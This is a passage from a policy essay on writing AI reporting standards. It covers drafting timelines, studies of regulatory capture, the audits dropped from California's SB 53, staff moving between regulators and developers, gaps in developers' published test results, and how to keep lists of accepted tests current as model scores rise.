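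The whole process would take about nine months. Collecting statements and running two Delphi rounds would take about 12 weeks, and writing the first draft another six. Comments on that draft would take six weeks, replies and a second draft six, comments on the second draft four, and the final text four, for a total of 38 weeks. The EU took about ten months for its code, which also covered copyright and several kinds of risk. A committee that writes only a reporting rule has less text to argue over, so it can spend more of its time on the replies.

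## Checking for capture and keeping the standard current

A committee can answer every comment it receives in those 38 weeks and still write a rule that mainly suits the companies it covers. Critics will call the rule captured, though people in AI policy often use that word for any rule a company liked. To judge whether the critics are right, a convener needs a stricter definition and checks on the text itself. Someone also has to keep the text up to date, because AI models can improve past a test faster than a committee can approve a new one.

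### What 17 interviews found about industry influence

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A bad rule that no company asked for is therefore a mistake rather than capture, and a good rule isn't capture just because a company proposed it.

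The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They asked how companies were influencing US policy on general-purpose AI. The table lists the six channels of influence that came up most often, with an invented example of how each could affect a reporting standard.

| Channel | Interviews | Possible effect on a reporting standard |
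|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | The committee starts from a company's own list of risks and metrics |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 | The chair hears one side's objections in much more detail |
| Influence over academics, for instance through funding | 10 | An "independent" professor depends on a developer's computing credits |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 | Drafters see the tests that went well |
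| Status | 7 | Members defer to a famous engineer on how much risk the public should bear |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored events promote the company's version of a clause |

Four interviewees named donations and gifts. Only one suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of AI standards bodies. Most worried that industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, although that is what people usually mean when they accuse AI companies of capture. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time.

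These numbers show what informed people were worried about, but not how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. The interviewer showed people a list of channels and asked which mattered most, and this may have prompted some answers. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They also chose to study harmful influence, leaving out cases where companies improved a policy. Perhaps the biggest problem is that the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so two honest experts could agree about what a company did and still disagree about whether the outcome was against the public interest.

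Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles about major AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The abstract, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, reports 249 instances and urges policymakers to treat the situation as an emergency. However, news articles record only the tactics journalists noticed. Counting those tactics is a good way to learn what companies try, but it can't establish that a particular clause would have been stronger without them.

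There is reason to expect capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. By contrast, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that lawyers, media companies, health care and other groups threatened by AI could also sway a central regulator. A convener should therefore check for favours to any participant, including evaluators who want more work.

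### Four checks on a finished text

A company may get a clause it asked for because it was right. For example, the US Commerce Department should have listened when the trade associations told it not to collect sensitive reports by email. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research for the same point, that a rule matching one group's wishes isn't enough to establish capture. The following checks therefore cover both what the rule does and how it came about.

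To see which comments changed the text, a convener should compare the drafts clause by clause and match each important change to a comment and a reason. Counting how often an agency mentions a group's comments isn't enough. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 US federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, perhaps to protect themselves in court.

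The evidence behind the comment matters too. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society cited more research and law. This is some reassurance against the fear that companies bury officials in technical literature, at least through public comments. But the study measured what people sent, not what agencies did with it, and it didn't cover private meetings. If companies cite less evidence and still win most of the changes, the agency should be able to explain why. (There may be a good explanation, such as a cost that only the companies knew about.)

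A reviewer can test a rule by inventing a bad result and checking whether the text would require the developer to report it. Suppose a developer runs two trials with biology students, and the model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points in one and 35 in the other. A good rule would require the developer to report both. If the rule covers only "relevant" tests, or only those the developer ran under its own policy, the developer may be able to leave out the 35-point result.

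To see how much a standard leaves to the developer, a reader can go through its duties and mark where the developer chooses the content, the timing or whether the duty applies at all. Some discretion is unavoidable because nobody can specify every test in advance, but the developer should have to publish the reason for its choice. Simply counting the marks can mislead, because the freedom to decide whether to run a test matters more than any number of firm duties about the format of the results.

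**Who can see the evidence?** For each claim in a report, somebody outside the company should be able to look at the underlying records without its permission. For hazardous details, that may be one cleared official. If nobody can, the public has to take the company's word for the claim.

A text that fails these checks is weak, but perhaps only because the drafters were tired or short of time. It is reasonable to suspect capture when the weak clauses also trace back to the companies that gain from them and nobody has given a good reason for the wording.

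### The audits that SB 53 lost

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits of developers' compliance with the act from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement shortly before the final votes in September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, lists this among 13 changes, all made "to address opposition concerns".

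That wording shows that opponents influenced the text, but not which of them objected to audits or why. The analysis quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. The quoted passages criticize penalties, whistleblower rules, quarterly reports and the focus on large companies, but don't mention audits. We can infer little from that omission because the groups were responding to the amended bill, which no longer included audits.

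Even without the audits, large developers must summarise the results of the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, and they may not make materially misleading statements. The auditors would not have tested models themselves, but they would have had a reason to compare the published summary with the company's records and might have noticed a missing trial. Without them, an omission is most likely to come out through an employee. The same amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which the committee's staff noted would leave outside testers and auditors unprotected.

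The bill also leaves developers a great deal of discretion. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessors and security, but the developer chooses each approach. The most specific duties are in the basic transparency report that every frontier developer must publish. The report has seven required items, such as the release date and the languages the model supports, and none is a test result.

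A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of redactions it made and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The full records should therefore exist, but no outsider is responsible for routinely reading them.

This may amount to capture, since there is a decent case that removing the audit requirement harmed the public. The bill was meant to implement the recommendations of an expert group that had emphasised independent evaluation. Illinois has since required audits from 2028, which suggests that 2030 was not unreasonably early. Legislators also dropped mandatory audits from at least three other California bills.

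On the other hand, Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which also included audits, the year before. Supporters could reasonably prefer a law without audits to a second veto, and an audit of compliance with SB 53's vague reporting duties might not have found much. Removing the audits looks more like a political concession than a considered judgement about their value. It weakened the law, and too little has been published about the reasons to tell whether the public got something worthwhile in return. The three business groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, although the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

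### People who change jobs

The Carnegie report of November 2026 on implementing SB 53, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, has unusually open notes on where its contributors went next. Six of its 18 authors and advisers have moved, two to Coefficient Giving and one each to Anthropic, OpenAI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the California office that receives developers' reports.

These moves have benefits. A state office that hires one of the report's authors gets somebody who has already spent months on questions such as how detailed developers' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. At a company, an author can explain to engineers why the state wants a piece of information, which may improve the company's reports to the state.

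People who hope to work for a developer may go easy on it while writing the rules, even if nobody has offered them anything, and they may not notice they are doing it. A drafter who later joins a developer also knows where the rules are weakest. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected whoever wrote the first AI rules to be in high demand with companies. Another compared the field to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts had no ties to industry and no wish to work there after leaving government. Others did not yet consider moves from government to industry a major problem. One interviewee said that government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to review conflicts of interest properly.

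Disclosing the new employer helps, but readers also need to know when the job talks began and which parts of the text the person worked on. The Carnegie notes include neither. A drafting committee could record who proposed and argued for each clause. If a member joined a developer within a year, someone without such ties would reread that member's clauses and publish a short note on whether any should change. This might take a few days, and it wouldn't stop anyone from taking a job. The same review should follow a move to an evaluator or a funder with a stake in the rule.

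### What developers report in practice

A reporting standard should change what developers report, and two studies provide a baseline for measuring that change. One covers published test results, and the other covers companies' promises.

*Evaluation Cards* combines about 102,000 test results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors into one database, which covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Software then checks each result for the settings another team would need to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. Every result from tests of AI agents lacked the plan and the limits under which the agent worked.

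Developers left out more of the basic settings than third parties did. In the database's 180 cases where both had reported on the same model and benchmark, third parties had filled in 16.6% of these settings on average, and developers had filled in none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so developers' figures could rarely be checked against anyone else's. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

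Documentation of the benchmarks was also sparse. The researchers looked for information such as each benchmark's purpose and known limits, and the median benchmark's documentation contained 10.7% of it. No entry linked to a plan registered before the test.

The database may have missed some information that developers did report, such as a setting given deep inside a long document. Most of the benchmarks are also unrelated to weapons, so the figures are a poor guide to how carefully companies report on biological tests. They are better evidence of how companies report when nobody requires a common form.

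The other study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first appeared in December 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower marks for discretionary wording such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps are in practices that other companies already follow.

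The policies were especially weak on finding risks that nobody had listed in advance, where no company scored above 10%. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits.

A standard should require companies to publish what they change in their policies and why. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its policy but left them out of the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. xAI may have had a good technical reason for removing them, but outsiders can judge that only if the company publishes its reasoning.

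The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A company could earn marks for a precise threshold that was far too high, and a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write the policy of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI scored.

Even with these limits, both methods would be useful for judging a new rule. New York's and Illinois' reporting laws begin to apply in January 2027. Researchers could score reports from the months before, then score new ones a year later. If developers still left out nearly all the settings, the rule would be failing, whether or not anyone had captured it.

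### A test that outran the committees

Formal standards take years, and AI models can change a great deal in that time. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out unfamiliar, game-like tasks, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score among leading models at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness. The EU's first harmonised AI standard took almost seven times as long as that March-to-September rise to go from request to official citation.

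Suppose a committee had decided in March that developers must alert the government when a model passed 50% on ARC-AGI-3, thinking that this was years away. A model would have passed that threshold before the committee finished its first round of comments. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, and it is an extreme case. On SecureBio's harder virology test, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 35% and its o3 scored 44%. But a drafter can't know in advance which tests' scores will rise slowly.

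Other parts of a rule stay useful for much longer. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory of a task. A duty to name the harness would have been as useful in September as in March. The same is true of a duty to report the model version, the comparison group and the size of the trial.

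### Fixed duties and replaceable annexes

The obvious solution is to put the lasting duties in the main rule and the tests in a technical annex that officials can replace quickly. The main rule would require developers to test for biological uplift and report the comparison group. The annex would list the accepted tests and specify how much effort testers must put into them.

California has chosen a slower process. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of the developers it covers. Legislators replaced this with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. The first advice is due by January 2027. If legislators act on it in that year's session and the change takes effect the following January, as SB 53 did, the update will take about a year. The advice covers only definitions such as "frontier model", not the contents of reports. The EU act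 gives officials more discretion. When deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, they can consider test results, the size of the training data and the number of business users as well as computing power.

California's legislators had a fair reason for caution, because elected representatives should decide whom a law binds. That reason is much weaker for a list of tests. But an annex containing the list would attract less attention than a law, so a company that had argued unsuccessfully against a duty could weaken it by getting an easy test onto the list. The main rule should therefore prevent the annex from removing a required item or excusing a developer from reporting.

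Expiry dates are another way to keep a rule current, since they force somebody to decide whether it still makes sense. But if a duty expires before its replacement is ready, developers have no duty to meet, and anyone who wants a weaker rule can delay the replacement. It would be better to put expiry dates on exemptions and permissions to withhold information. Then the party that benefits has to make the case for renewal, and delay works against that party. An outdated test should stay on the list until officials have replaced it.

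Scheduled reviews are safer, though they can also come too late. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 could have risen from almost nothing to above 60% between two six-monthly reviews. Officials should also review a test early when the best score passes a level they set beforehand. If that level had been 30%, Claude Opus 5's score would have triggered a review about six weeks before Astra's score. Six weeks is enough time to start work on a replacement but not to finish it, so officials should always have a harder test in preparation.

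Frequent changes are a problem because nobody can compare this year's model with last year's if the test is new. When a new test replaces an old one, developers should run both for one round of reports. The extra work is a good reason to keep a test that still separates strong models from weak ones.

The table shows one way to divide control.

| Part of the rule | Review | Who drafts changes | Who decides |
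|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report, and to whom | Every two years | Officials | Legislature |
| What every report must contain | Every two years; additions at any time | Academic groups and evaluators | Government agency |
| Accepted tests and minimum effort | Every six months, or early if scores rise | Measurement institute with academics, evaluators and domain experts | Government agency |
| Hazardous details of tests | Same as the tests | Domain experts with government specialists | Security agency, after an outside cleared review |
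| Alarm levels | Every year | Domain experts and statisticians without developer funding | Minister or agency head |

Developers should comment on every change, and they will often be the first to notice that a test no longer works. They shouldn't control an annex, because the choice of test can determine whether their product looks dangerous. A standards body would be too slow to maintain the list of tests, though the agency could adopt that body's definitions. The recusal rule for committee members who wrote a candidate test should apply here too.

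The agency needs limits as well. It should record each proposed change to the annex in the public log and take comments for two weeks, as it would for a late change to the main rule. In an emergency, such as finding that models have learned the answers to a test, it could act at once and take comments afterwards. Before any change takes effect, someone outside the agency should apply the four checks to the new version, starting with whether a bad result would still have to be reported.
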